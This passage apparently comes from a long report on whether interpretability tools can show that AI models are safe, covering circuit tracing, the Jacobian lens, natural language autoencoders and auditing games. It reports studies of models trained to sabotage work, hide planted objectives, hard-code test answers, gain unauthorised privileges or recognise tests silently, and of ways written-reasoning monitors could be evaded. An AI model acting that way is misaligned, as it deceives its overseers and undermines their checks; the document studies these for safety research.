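The last step is to intervene in the original model. When the researchers suppressed the features for a final digit of 6 in "36+59", Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91. More systematic tests on the small model found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and its measured effect in the original model. The closer copy predicted the effects of a change fairly well one layer later, but much worse many layers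 later. In their case studies, the researchers typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect, which makes the checks somewhat easier to pass.

### What the graphs leave out and how long they take

The method failed to give satisfying insight into about three-quarters of the prompts the team tried, often because it doesn't explain the model's attention. Given a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to this output, but not that the model attended to that word because it had followed "Aunt". When Haiku correctly answers B, for 1945, to a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer back to the option labelled B but doesn't show how the model selected that option.

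Error nodes can also hide the part of the computation that researchers want to explain. On one unusual request that Haiku refused, almost every node on the prompt was an error node, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the cause of the refusal. They suspect that the transcoder did badly because the text was so unlike its training data. The graphs also show only active features by default, so they can miss cases where a model's behavior depends on a feature being switched off. For instance, Haiku has features for being unable to answer that are on by default, and familiar names suppress them.

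Lindsey and colleagues report that when the method works, a trained researcher can often spot the key mechanisms within ten minutes and see the overall picture in one or two hours, though checking it can take longer. Each graph explains a single token. At an hour per graph, analyzing an answer with 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. A researcher could skip most tokens because they are trivial, but she would need a way to tell which ones matter. Anthropic said that extending the analysis to thousands of words would require improving the method and perhaps using AI to make sense of the results.

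Larger transcoders help in some ways. As Ameisen and colleagues added features, the reconstruction error fell and the features scored better on automated tests of interpretability. But the features became more specific. Haiku completes twelve prompts with "during", yet no single feature was active on all twelve. The copy's predictions about interventions also became slightly less faithful. Even with 30 million features, the reconstruction error for Haiku was 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the much smaller model with 10 million features.

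On the other hand, a more capable model can be easier to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues illustrated addition with Haiku because the patterns were clearer there than in the 18-layer model. Haiku also shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model does, so a researcher who understands a feature in English has more reason to expect it to work the same way in French. Although a larger model's computation is harder to trace as a whole, its parts aren't necessarily harder to recognise.

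### Automation on open models

Other researchers can now generate attribution graphs without building the tools themselves. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that produces them for popular open models. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) reports tests on models with up to 14 billion parameters, about one-seventieth the size of an open model with a trillion parameters.

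Labelling and grouping the features took much of the human effort in 2025. Ameisen and colleagues found that year that human labels were more reliable than automatic ones and that no automatic grouping method was good enough. ADAG has since automated both steps, and NeuronScope has automated the description of individual neurons, on Llama models with 8 billion parameters. These systems could save much time, but people still have to check the results, because faster labelling also produces errors more quickly.

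Automation can also waste effort if most of the computation is irrelevant to safety. For example, many of the features in a graph for an addition problem only represent that the prompt is about numbers. A developer might do better to look for the small part of a large model that does its deliberate reasoning.

### Reading what a model could put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) searched several Claude models for activation patterns that the models could put into words. They were looking for something similar to the global workspace described by a theory in neuroscience. According to that theory, most of the brain's work is unconscious, and a small amount of information becomes available to many processes at once.

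Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations at one layer affects the model's final layer, at the same token or a later one. The researchers average this effect over a thousand texts, which removes most of what is peculiar to any one of them. The result is a table of numbers *J* for each layer. For activations *h*, leaving out a normalisation step, the lens computes

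word scores = U × J × h

where *U* is the model's own table for turning its final activations into scores for each possible next token. Sorting the scores gives a short list of words the model is disposed to say, now or later. There is no dictionary of millions of features to train, and a person can read the list at once.

The patterns on these lists make up what the researchers call the J-space. It accounts for at most 10% of the variance in Claude's activations, and only about 25 of its patterns are meaningfully active at a time. In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the model's representation of each item into a J-space part, which held 6 to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. When they replaced the J-space part with another item's, the new item appeared among the model's top five answers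 in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder at the same strength.

The lens selects patterns for their effect on words, so it is not very surprising that they control what the model reports. The tests of reasoning are more informative. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appears in the J-space although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer, and replacing it with "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. When the researchers removed the most active J-space contents throughout a text, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its score on multi-step reasoning fell nearly to zero.

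This is better evidence for the scale premise than the circuit-tracing results. The main experiments used Sonnet 4.5, and the researchers confirmed key results on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, all commercial models newer than the one in the Dallas study. They also examined a model that other researchers had trained to write subtly sabotaged code. On ordinary coding requests, its J-space contained "secretly" and "fraud", even where the output looked unremarkable.

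However, the method is fast because it leaves out most of the model. It lists only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. It can also miss information the model is using. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to predict the next word of a passage set in the past, it kept to the past tense, but "past" never appeared in the J-space. The word appeared only when they asked when the events took place. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed which language Claude named, but Claude still continued a Spanish text in Spanish. Well-practised skills seem to bypass the J-space, so the lens would be better at revealing a harmful plan that takes deliberate reasoning than a harmful habit.

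### Models that reason in vectors

Researchers developed circuit tracing and the Jacobian lens on ordinary transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers once before producing a word. A looped design, like the one Fortune reported for GPT-6 Astra, passes a token through the same layers more than once. Researchers would have to find out whether a feature means the same thing on the second pass through a layer as on the first, and they might need a separate lens for each pass.

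A larger change would be to let the model reason without words. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, mostly at Meta, described one such method, Coconut, in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). The model uses its final activations, a long list of numbers called a vector, directly as its next input instead of writing a token and reading it back.

A small version of GPT-2 using Coconut got 97% of a set of logic puzzles right, against 77.5% for a version that wrote out its steps, and needed far fewer steps. It did worse on school mathematics problems, with 34% against 43%. Coconut's possible advantage is that a vector can hold more information than a token. A token from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 carries at most 16 bits, while a vector of 768 numbers takes up over 12,000 bits at 16 bits per number. Much of that capacity is surely wasted, but a developer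 who learned to use even a small part of it at scale would have a strong reason to drop the written steps.

Developers would then lose the written reasoning that monitors read, and a safety case would have to rely more on interpretability just when the tools had to work on a new kind of model. The vectors are still activations, so researchers can record and change them. Cywiński, Bussmann and colleagues applied standard tools to a small model of this kind in *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?* (2025) and found intermediate results of simple arithmetic problems in its vectors. That is encouraging, but arithmetic is an easy case because the researchers know which intermediate results to look for.

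The Jacobian lens might degrade more, since it depends on the model representing its reasoning in terms of words it could say. A model that never has to write down intermediate steps might be less likely to do this. But Anthropic found that the J-space already exists after the first stage of training, in which a model only learns to predict text. A model that learned from text first and began to reason in vectors later might therefore keep it, though finding out would require training such a model.

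Models still depended on written reasoning in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that paraphrasing the model's written reasoning did not hurt its performance on mathematics problems, so the useful content was in the ordinary meaning of the words. Meaningless filler such as "1 2 3" did help the model slightly, because it gives the model extra computation without any meaningful text to monitor. Anthropic considers this a much smaller risk, because the filler lets the model do more work in parallel but not build a long chain of steps.

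### Building a legible model from the start

Developers could also change the design to make models easier to read. In November 2025, Leo Gao, Achyuta Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They allowed each neuron only a few connections to try to prevent the tangle that researchers use SAEs to undo after training.

After each training step, the researchers kept the largest weights and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They trained the models on Python code and gave them simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance above a fixed level.

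The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe in full. One neuron detects a quotation mark, and another detects whether it is single or double. At the end of the text, an attention layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. This description includes the attention step that attribution graphs leave out. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

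Understanding a circuit also let the researchers predict mistakes. One model computed how deeply a list was nested by averaging over the brackets in the text, so they expected a long context to dilute the signal and cause mistakes, which it did. Sharkey and colleagues include this kind of prediction in their standard for understanding a network.

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model of the same ability, partly because AI chips are built to multiply full tables of numbers. If an ordinary model cost $10 million to train, a sparse one that matched it would cost $1 billion to $10 billion. At a given size, a sparser model is easier to interpret but less capable. Larger sparse models offer a better trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and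 Qwen3-32B has hundreds of times as many parameters.

A developer is therefore unlikely to replace its best model with a sparse one soon. Gao and colleagues also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with connections that translate between their activations, so that changing a concept in the sparse model could change the ordinary model's behaviour. If this works on larger models, a developer could build an interpretable copy of just the computation relevant to a safety question. But the copy, like the replacement model in circuit tracing, might work differently from the original, and the early results don't rule this out.

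### Training on the readings

Even if a tool works on models of any size and design, developers can make its readings less informative by using them in training. A clean reading is evidence that a model is sound because a flawed model is less likely to produce one. If a developer rewards clean readings, training may remove the flaw, or it may change the reading and leave the flaw in place, and the reading alone doesn't show which happened.

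Some invented numbers show why people disagree about this. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a harmful aim. A probe gives a clean reading for 95% of sound models and 10% of flawed ones. If nobody has trained on the probe, a clean reading lowers the probability of a harmful aim to

(0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.012

or 1.2%. Now suppose the developer trains on the probe until every model gives a clean reading, and that this removes the aim in half of the flawed models. The probability of a harmful aim before anyone looks at the probe falls from 10% to 5%, so training has made the average model safer. But the clean reading no longer says anything about which models are flawed, and the probability stays at 5%. The developer has a better model on average and worse evidence about the one it is about to release.

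The debate became heated in early 2026, when Goodfire said it wanted to use interpretability to guide what models learn as well as to inspect them after training. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* (2026) used probes to identify claims that a model was probably making up, then rewarded the model for correcting them. The resulting system, based on the open model Gemma 3 12B, was 58% less likely to hallucinate than the original and did about as well on standard benchmarks. The probes ran on a frozen copy of the original model, so training did not directly change the activations they read.

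Critics called this "the most forbidden technique", after the title of a 2025 essay by Zvi Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz argued that developers should train a model on its final output and keep their methods for examining its reasoning out of training. If they optimise against those methods, they can no longer tell what the model is doing. Amodei gave a similar reason for treating interpretability as a test set. The loss might also be hard to notice, because the tool's results would still look good.

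Neel Nanda defended the research in a 2026 LessWrong post, *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He pointed out that safety researchers, including himself, had worked on such methods for some time. He was unsure whether developers should use them on their most advanced models, but thought it would be a mistake not to find out, since the methods might help with safety. Some properties, such as honesty, are hard to reward by judging only a model's answers, because a grader often can't tell whether the model believes what it wrote.

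These positions are largely compatible. Experiments on a small open model don't make a more advanced model harder to inspect, and they are the only way to learn how quickly training makes a tool's readings unreliable. The objection is strongest when a developer trains a model with the same tool that will later be used to help decide whether to approve it. The developer could train with one tool and reserve another for that decision, but this works only if training with the first leaves the second reliable, and two probes that read the same activations may fail together.

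Gurnee and colleagues' work on the Jacobian lens includes an intermediate case. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on ethical principles when interrupted mid-task and asked for them, but did not reward any reading from the lens. When the model later worked without interruption, its average dishonesty score on a test about fabricated software bugs fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 1 means presenting the fabrication as real. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" also became more common in its J-space.

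After this training, seeing "honestly" in the J-space would be weaker evidence of honesty than before, because the training encourages such words to appear there. To test whether the words affected behaviour, the researchers suppressed 176 related patterns. This raised the dishonesty score to 0.22, almost its original level, but left the untrained model's score unchanged, so the new contents were responsible for most of the improvement. In a second test, on role-play with a hidden instruction to deceive the user, suppressing such patterns reversed only part of the gain. Suppressing a pattern can show whether it still affects behaviour after training has made its presence less informative.

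### Contamination in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's April 2026 risk update treats this problem as one reason its safety evidence could be misleading. It uses "Goodharting" for cases where a model learns to do well on an evaluation in a narrow way, so that the result no longer reflects the model's behavior in similar situations. The name comes from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

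Anthropic says it did not train Mythos Preview against any monitoring of activations or written reasoning, with two exceptions. Filters with access to written reasoning screened some of the example transcripts used in training. A technical error also gave the code that calculates rewards access to the model's written reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. The affected episodes involved using a computer's graphical interface, office work and some science problems. Both exceptions concern written reasoning, so they do not directly compromise readings of activations. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic does not know how much it changed Mythos Preview's reasoning.

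Audits and monitors can still influence training when a developer avoids training on them directly. Anthropic sometimes changes its training process when they reveal a problem. To limit overfitting, it looks for the root cause, builds a separate small evaluation that reproduces the problem, and tests fixes on it. The data for the fix comes from a third source, and Anthropic does not use the original audits and monitors to develop the fix. For Mythos Preview, it added training tasks that penalised behaviour such as gaining unauthorised privileges, after seeing this during early internal use. It deliberately made these tasks unlike its evaluations.

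Anthropic concludes that the risk of Goodharting in its alignment evaluations was low. The procedure is sensible, but the conclusion is the company's own judgement. The technical error also shows that a signal can enter training despite a policy against it. A probe score could reach the reward code by a similar accident, so a reviewer who relies on a clean probe reading would also need to check the training records.

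## Whether partial understanding can show that a model is safe

Even if training has not contaminated a reading, the reading may describe only a small part of the model, because researchers examine only some features, layers and conversations. The coverage premise is that this partial understanding can be enough to support the conclusion that the model is safe.

### Finding a flaw and ruling one out

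An auditor can show that a model has a harmful aim by finding one good lead and confirming it, but to certify that the model has no such aim, she needs to be confident about everything she didn't examine.

A blind test at Anthropic illustrates the difference. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data, and added two harmless versions. An AI agent put the models through simulated tasks and produced about 2,100 transcripts. A human auditor then had two hours to identify the saboteurs, and he classified all five models correctly. He was more than 97% sure about the saboteurs, because he had found transcripts in which they clearly did damage or wrote about their hidden goal. For the harmless models, he could only say that the probability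 of sabotage was below 50%.

Part of this gap is specific to the experiment, since the harmless versions behaved more erratically than the Claude models Anthropic sells. The audit also used only behavioural methods, on models that had not been trained to hide anything. But an auditor who reads activations faces the same asymmetry. A single transcript or circuit can show that a model is unsafe, but no single transcript or circuit can show that it is safe.

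Nanda thinks that models contain some clean structure and also a long tail of special-case rules and half-learned habits. He considers this long tail one of the main reasons why interpretability will not become highly reliable. He guesses that important abilities, including deception, belong to the clean part, but he can't be sure. Nobody knows whether an auditor would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model before a failed search for deception was strong evidence that the model wasn't deceptive. Nanda is more hopeful that interpretability could demonstrate misalignment where it exists. When a reader mentioned a probe for strategic deception with a reported accuracy of 95 to 99%, he replied that he would be shocked if probes gave more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar material and new generations of models. He has limited confidence in his overall view, because it is a forecast about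 future research and large numbers of AI researchers might find better methods.

The share of a model that researchers understand also differs from their chance of catching a harmful aim. Suppose they have explained 99% of a model and would recognise the aim nine times out of ten if it lay in the explained part. If the aim is equally likely to be anywhere in the model, they catch it with probability 0.99 × 0.9, or about 0.89. If there is an even chance that it lies in the unexplained 1%, the probability falls to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The second case is realistic because interpretability tools tend to do worst on unusual material, such as the strange request whose refusal Ameisen and colleagues could not trace.

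### Would 99.9% be enough?

One reader of Nanda's essay proposed that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the remaining 0.1%, along with any deception circuit in it. This reduced model might be good enough to automate research or to supervise the original. Researchers would not have to prove that the original was safe, because they would not have to trust it.

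Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agreed in principle. But as far as he knew, no explanation had accounted for more than about 20 to 50% of the part of a model it was supposed to explain, and those parts were tiny. A developer that ran only the parts of a model it understood would currently have a much weaker model, as OpenAI found when it ran GPT-4 on activations reconstructed by a sparse autoencoder.

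Another reply raised doubts about what "understood" means. Researchers often treat activations as understood if a sparse autoencoder can rebuild them from labelled features. The rebuilt activations may still carry information that nobody has noticed, either in the exact strength of each feature or in features whose labels are slightly wrong. A stricter definition might solve this, but the understood part could still be a long list of rules that each make sense but have unexpected effects together. According to the same reply, the plan might still help if anyone could carry it out.

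Even the remaining 0.1% of Qwen3-32B would be about 33 million parameters, enough for a small language model. The proposal is a coherent answer to Nanda, but it depends on far more understanding than current methods can provide.

Another reader thought that safety required much less than a complete inventory. In this reader's view, a capable model that is nearly aligned will either hide its remaining flaws or help its developers correct them in the next model. Developers would need to know only whether deception is common and rising from one model to the next, or rare and falling, which they could learn from a rough measure. But that measure would miss deception too rare to appear in the sample, and a model might deceive people in only one kind of situation.

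### The search for a planted objective

Researchers can plant a flaw in a model and measure how often auditors find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a language model a hidden objective and trained the model to conceal it. The objective was to do whatever the model believed reward models would score highly, even where their scores were mistaken. Reward models are networks that score a language model's answers during training. Teams of human auditors then investigated the model without knowing its objective, in the kind of exercise that encouraged Amodei. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found the objective.

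Four teams, three of which won, are too small a sample to establish a detection rate, and a team that has learned the answer can't play again. Anthropic therefore replaced the people with AI agents, which don't remember earlier attempts. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools won the same game in 13% of its attempts. The agent tended to fix on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. They concluded that interpretability and a tool for searching the training data were key to winning.

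The two tools were less independent than this suggests. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that the agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the target model, but failed with one trained on data that left out the documents used to plant the objective. The SAE may have served as a complicated way to search the training data for incriminating texts. That is still useful to a developer, which has its own training data. But a harmful aim might arise from many individually innocent texts, leaving no incriminating document to find.

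### How a natural language autoencoder works

In May 2026 Anthropic published a tool that might reveal a hidden aim without the training data. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) compresses activations and rebuilds them, as an SAE does, but its compressed form is a short passage of English instead of a list of feature strengths. It consists of two networks that start as copies of the model under study:

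- The verbalizer receives the activations *h* from one layer, at one token, and writes a description *z*. It gets them in place of a word in a fixed prompt that asks for an explanation.
- The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to produce the original activations.

Training reduces the reconstruction error, averaged over many activations:

Loss = |h − R(z)|²

Here *R(z)* is the reconstructor's output. The researchers report the result as the share of variance explained,

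1 − Loss / V

where *V* is the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

Two untrained copies would produce nonsense, so the researchers first trained them on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the texts that produced the activations. This gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for descriptions that helped the reconstructor. This raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8, which still left 20 to 40% of the variance unexplained.

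NLA texts are worth taking seriously because a description unrelated to the activations should be useless for rebuilding them. But rebuilding could also succeed if the two networks developed a private code that only looked like English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstruction score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

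A description can contain false claims even when it allows good reconstruction. When Claude Opus 4.6 read the first line of a couplet about a man grabbing a carrot, one NLA description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which did not appear in the text. The rate of such inventions stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about the general theme of a text were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim tended to hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

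These findings all concern claims about text the model had read, which anyone can check against the original. When an NLA describes what a model is planning, researchers have no such text to check and need other evidence. For the couplet, the NLA indicated that Opus 4.6 was already planning to end the second line with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, turned both versions into activations, and steered the model with the difference. This produced the intended change in rhyme about half the time, often with awkward results. The description had therefore captured something that affected the output, but not the whole plan.

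An NLA could also invent more than a probe or an SAE could, because its verbalizer is a language model and might infer things that the activations don't contain. It might also miss information that a model uses but can't put into words, such as the trigger for a planted backdoor.

### The audit with and without training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tried NLAs on the hidden-objective game, using a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model had first learned from invented documents about a non-existent Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models. They ranged from a preference for chocolate in recipes to a reluctance to tell users to see a doctor. Further training had taught it to act on 47 of them and to hide that it was doing so.

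The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To win, it had to establish that the model knew its odd habits exploited recognised errors in reward models; listing the habits was not enough. Another Claude model graded the reports, after two of the researchers adjusted its instructions to make its grading match their own judgement of 22 reports.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with an NLA and no access to the training data won between 12% and 15% of the time. Without an NLA, they won less than 3% of the time, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent noticed an oddity such as chocolate in a recipe, read the NLA's descriptions of the answer, and found a phrase like "known reward model biases". SAEs revealed features for individual biases but not the idea that connected them.

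This is good evidence that reading activations can supply a lead that is hard to get from behaviour. The NLA's training texts did not mention the fake paper, but the NLA began as a copy of the target model and so inherited what that model had learned. A real audit would have the same advantage.

The researchers also had an advantage in choosing which layer to read. They read one just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned specific biases but never reward models. An auditor looking for an unknown aim wouldn't know which layer to read, and could choose one where the aim doesn't show.

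NLAs also helped with only part of the task. They did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found. When agents could search the texts from the first stage of training, which included the invented documents, searching alone worked well and an NLA added nothing. The researchers had also changed the grading rules from the earlier agent study to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, which the old rules undervalued. Because both the grading rules and the auditor were different, the 12 to 15% can't be compared with the 13% or 42% from 2025.

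The computation required limits coverage further. An NLA generates hundreds of tokens about the activations at a single token, so reading every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, and auditors have to sample. In a test that gave Opus 4.6 a chance to blackmail an engineer, the researchers applied the NLA to 50 random tokens from responses that ran to several thousand. Signs that the model suspected a test appeared less often in the NLA's output than explicit statements of that suspicion appeared in the model's responses.

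Suppose a suspicious thought is readable at only 20 of a response's 5,000 tokens. An auditor who reads 50 of the 5,000 at random will miss it about 82% of the time. Auditors therefore have to decide how much of the network's activity to read, as well as how much of the network they must understand, which is the question Nanda asked.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

One game with one objective can't show how well a tool works in general. Sheshadri and colleagues built a broader test from 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

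Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in some models by training them on example conversations that displayed it, and in others by training them on documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder method or a harsher one that also penalised confessions. Before this step, models trained on documents confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts. The researchers report that the harsher method cut this to about 2%.

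The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each attempt and succeeded if any of them was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tools were behavioural. One used a helper model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text instead of in the usual chat format. This raised the success rate to 58%. Two similar tools raised it to about 52% and 53%.

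Interpretability tools improved agents' performance on some models and worsened it on others. On models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from conversations and received the milder training, the tools made almost no difference. On models that received the harsher training, agents did 3 to 4 percentage points worse with the tools than without them.

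A tool that reveals good evidence can still make an auditor perform worse if she misreads it or stops looking elsewhere. One target model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers the tests expected. An SAE surfaced features for competitive programming, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. Steering models towards honesty worked even less well, as it made them admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%.

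Interpretability tools also had clear successes. Some of the models argued against AI regulation when users asked about specific laws. For one of them, the agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, whose features pointed it to the subject. With the best behavioural tools, it did so in 15 of 16.

These results don't settle how NLAs would compare, because the benchmark came out before them. Activation oracles, a related tool that answers questions about activations, were among the best interpretability tools in the benchmark. The auditor, Haiku 4.5, is also a small model by 2026 standards, and a stronger one might make better use of the same evidence.

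The benchmark is most useful for the coverage premise because it varies the training while keeping the 14 behaviours the same. Averaged over all tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. A later paper, *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, found a similar split with a method that looks for what further training changed in a model. The method clearly beat earlier tools on models trained on documents but stayed near the baseline on those trained on conversations. A success rate therefore depends on the tool, the auditor and how the flaw was planted.

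### Do planted flaws resemble real ones?

A developer wants to know about flaws that nobody planted, which are probably harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's representations, while a problem that emerged over the whole of training might be more diffuse. Planted flaws also tend to come with names. The NLA could produce the phrase "known reward model biases" because the target model had been trained on documents that used such terms. An aim that no document described might have no convenient name inside the model. The auditors also knew that there was something to find, as did the blue teams that encouraged Amodei.

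Real flaws could be easier to find in other respects. The researchers deliberately trained their targets to resist confession, whereas a flaw that arises by accident may have no such defence and may be visible in ordinary use. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages, and NLA descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as someone whose first language was not English. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. Interpretability therefore helped to explain a flaw that nobody had planted. But the researchers already knew about the flaw from the model's answers, so the case is evidence that interpretability can help diagnose known flaws, not that it can find flaws that leave no trace in behaviour.

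Nobody can measure the detection rate for hidden aims that arise by themselves, because that would require a set of models known to have them. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* notes that planted behaviours may be unrepresentative and leaves open how developers could rule out problems that an audit missed. Planting flaws in more varied ways would help, because if a tool found them at a similar rate however they were planted, it would be more reasonable to expect the same rate for flaws that arise by themselves. So far, the rates differ a lot between planting methods.

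### What a clean audit is worth

The earlier calculation for Amodei's 2027 goal works for any detection rate. Let *p* be the probability of a hidden aim before the audit and *d* the probability that the audit finds the aim if there is one. If the audit never raises a false alarm, the probability of a hidden aim after a clean result is

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

With *p* at 10% and *d* at 12%, this is 0.088 / 0.988, or about 8.9%. The table gives the result for other detection rates.

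| Share of hidden aims the audit catches | Probability of a hidden aim after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 12% | 8.9% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.11% |

The 12% is the lower end of the range for agents with an NLA. It isn't a general detection rate for NLAs, because it comes from one model with one planted objective, one auditor and a layer chosen with prior knowledge. The true rate for a real hidden aim could be higher or much lower. The calculation shows only how little finding nothing would mean if the rate were 12%. Even at that rate, if the tool did find a hidden aim and other evidence confirmed it, the developer would have learned something decisive, and the many failed attempts wouldn't matter.

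A developer could repeat the audit. Twenty independent attempts, each with a 12% chance of success, would have a 92% chance of finding the aim at least once, and a clean result from all of them would reduce the probability that the model has the aim from 10% to below 1%. But the attempts would share the same tool, the same layer and the same kind of auditor. If the aim doesn't show at that layer, all twenty will miss it. The 2025 agents' results suggest that repetition helps less than this arithmetic implies. Four independent attempts at 13% each would have a 43% chance of at least one success, which is about the rate the researchers got from pooling many agents.

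Pooling also makes it harder to ignore false alarms. In a real audit, the developer would have twenty reports that disagree and, unlike in a game, no grader who knows the answer and can pick out the one that is right. Sheshadri and colleagues' agents offered ten guesses per attempt, so even a successful attempt could include nine wrong suspicions. An audit that always produces a suspicion can't clear any model, and the success rates don't show how often the agents would suspect a model with no planted behaviour, because all 56 of the models tested had one.

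How high the detection rate must be depends on the decision. For the firm that wants a model to run a power grid, even a 1% chance of a hidden aim might be too much. For an audit that finds nothing to lower that chance from 10% to 0.1%, it would have to be able to catch about 99.1% of hidden aims. To show that detection rate with 95% confidence, the audit would have to find about 330 planted flaws in a row, compared with 59 for a detection rate of 95%.

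## How much interpretability has counted in decisions about real models

Developers have had to approve models without an audit that reliable. Anthropic's published risk assessments describe the evidence it used instead, and a reader can apply the removal test by ignoring any evidence that came from a model's internals. This takes some judgement, because Anthropic gives its ratings in words such as "very low" and doesn't quantify how much each kind of evidence contributes.

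### The pilot report and Claude Sonnet 4.5

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) assessed the risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report was practice for the fuller safety argument that the company's policy would require for more capable models. It focused on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's most capable model when writing began, and rated the risk as very low but not completely negligible.

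The report's summary bases this rating on the model's capabilities, its behaviour and the safeguards around it. It expresses moderate confidence that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without getting caught. METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a separate team inside Anthropic reviewed the report and had access to further evidence. Both endorsed the rating but questioned some of the arguments. Accepting these grounds doesn't require reading the model's activations, so the rating survives the removal test. The exercise also led Anthropic to change its training, partly to make models' written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor.

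The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, describes a more specific use of interpretability. Researchers used steering to study evaluation awareness, a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is in a test. They tried to suppress the pattern that represents "this is a test" and checked whether the model's behaviour changed. For example, if a model misbehaved in 2% of ordinary runs and 6% of steered ones, that would suggest it had behaved well partly because it recognised the test. If the rate stayed at 2%, either recognition made no difference or the steering failed to remove it.

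Steering of this kind checks a behavioural test but can't replace it. Without the steered runs, a reviewer would still have the ordinary results for Sonnet 4.5, but less reason to believe that they predict how the model behaves in real use.

### What Opus 4.6 recognised without saying so

Anthropic's researchers used natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to check whether Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, recognized that it was being tested without saying so. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that the NLAs' descriptions indicated test recognition in more than 5% of cases in 10 of 16 evaluations. In most of the evaluations, the model itself almost never mentioned a test.

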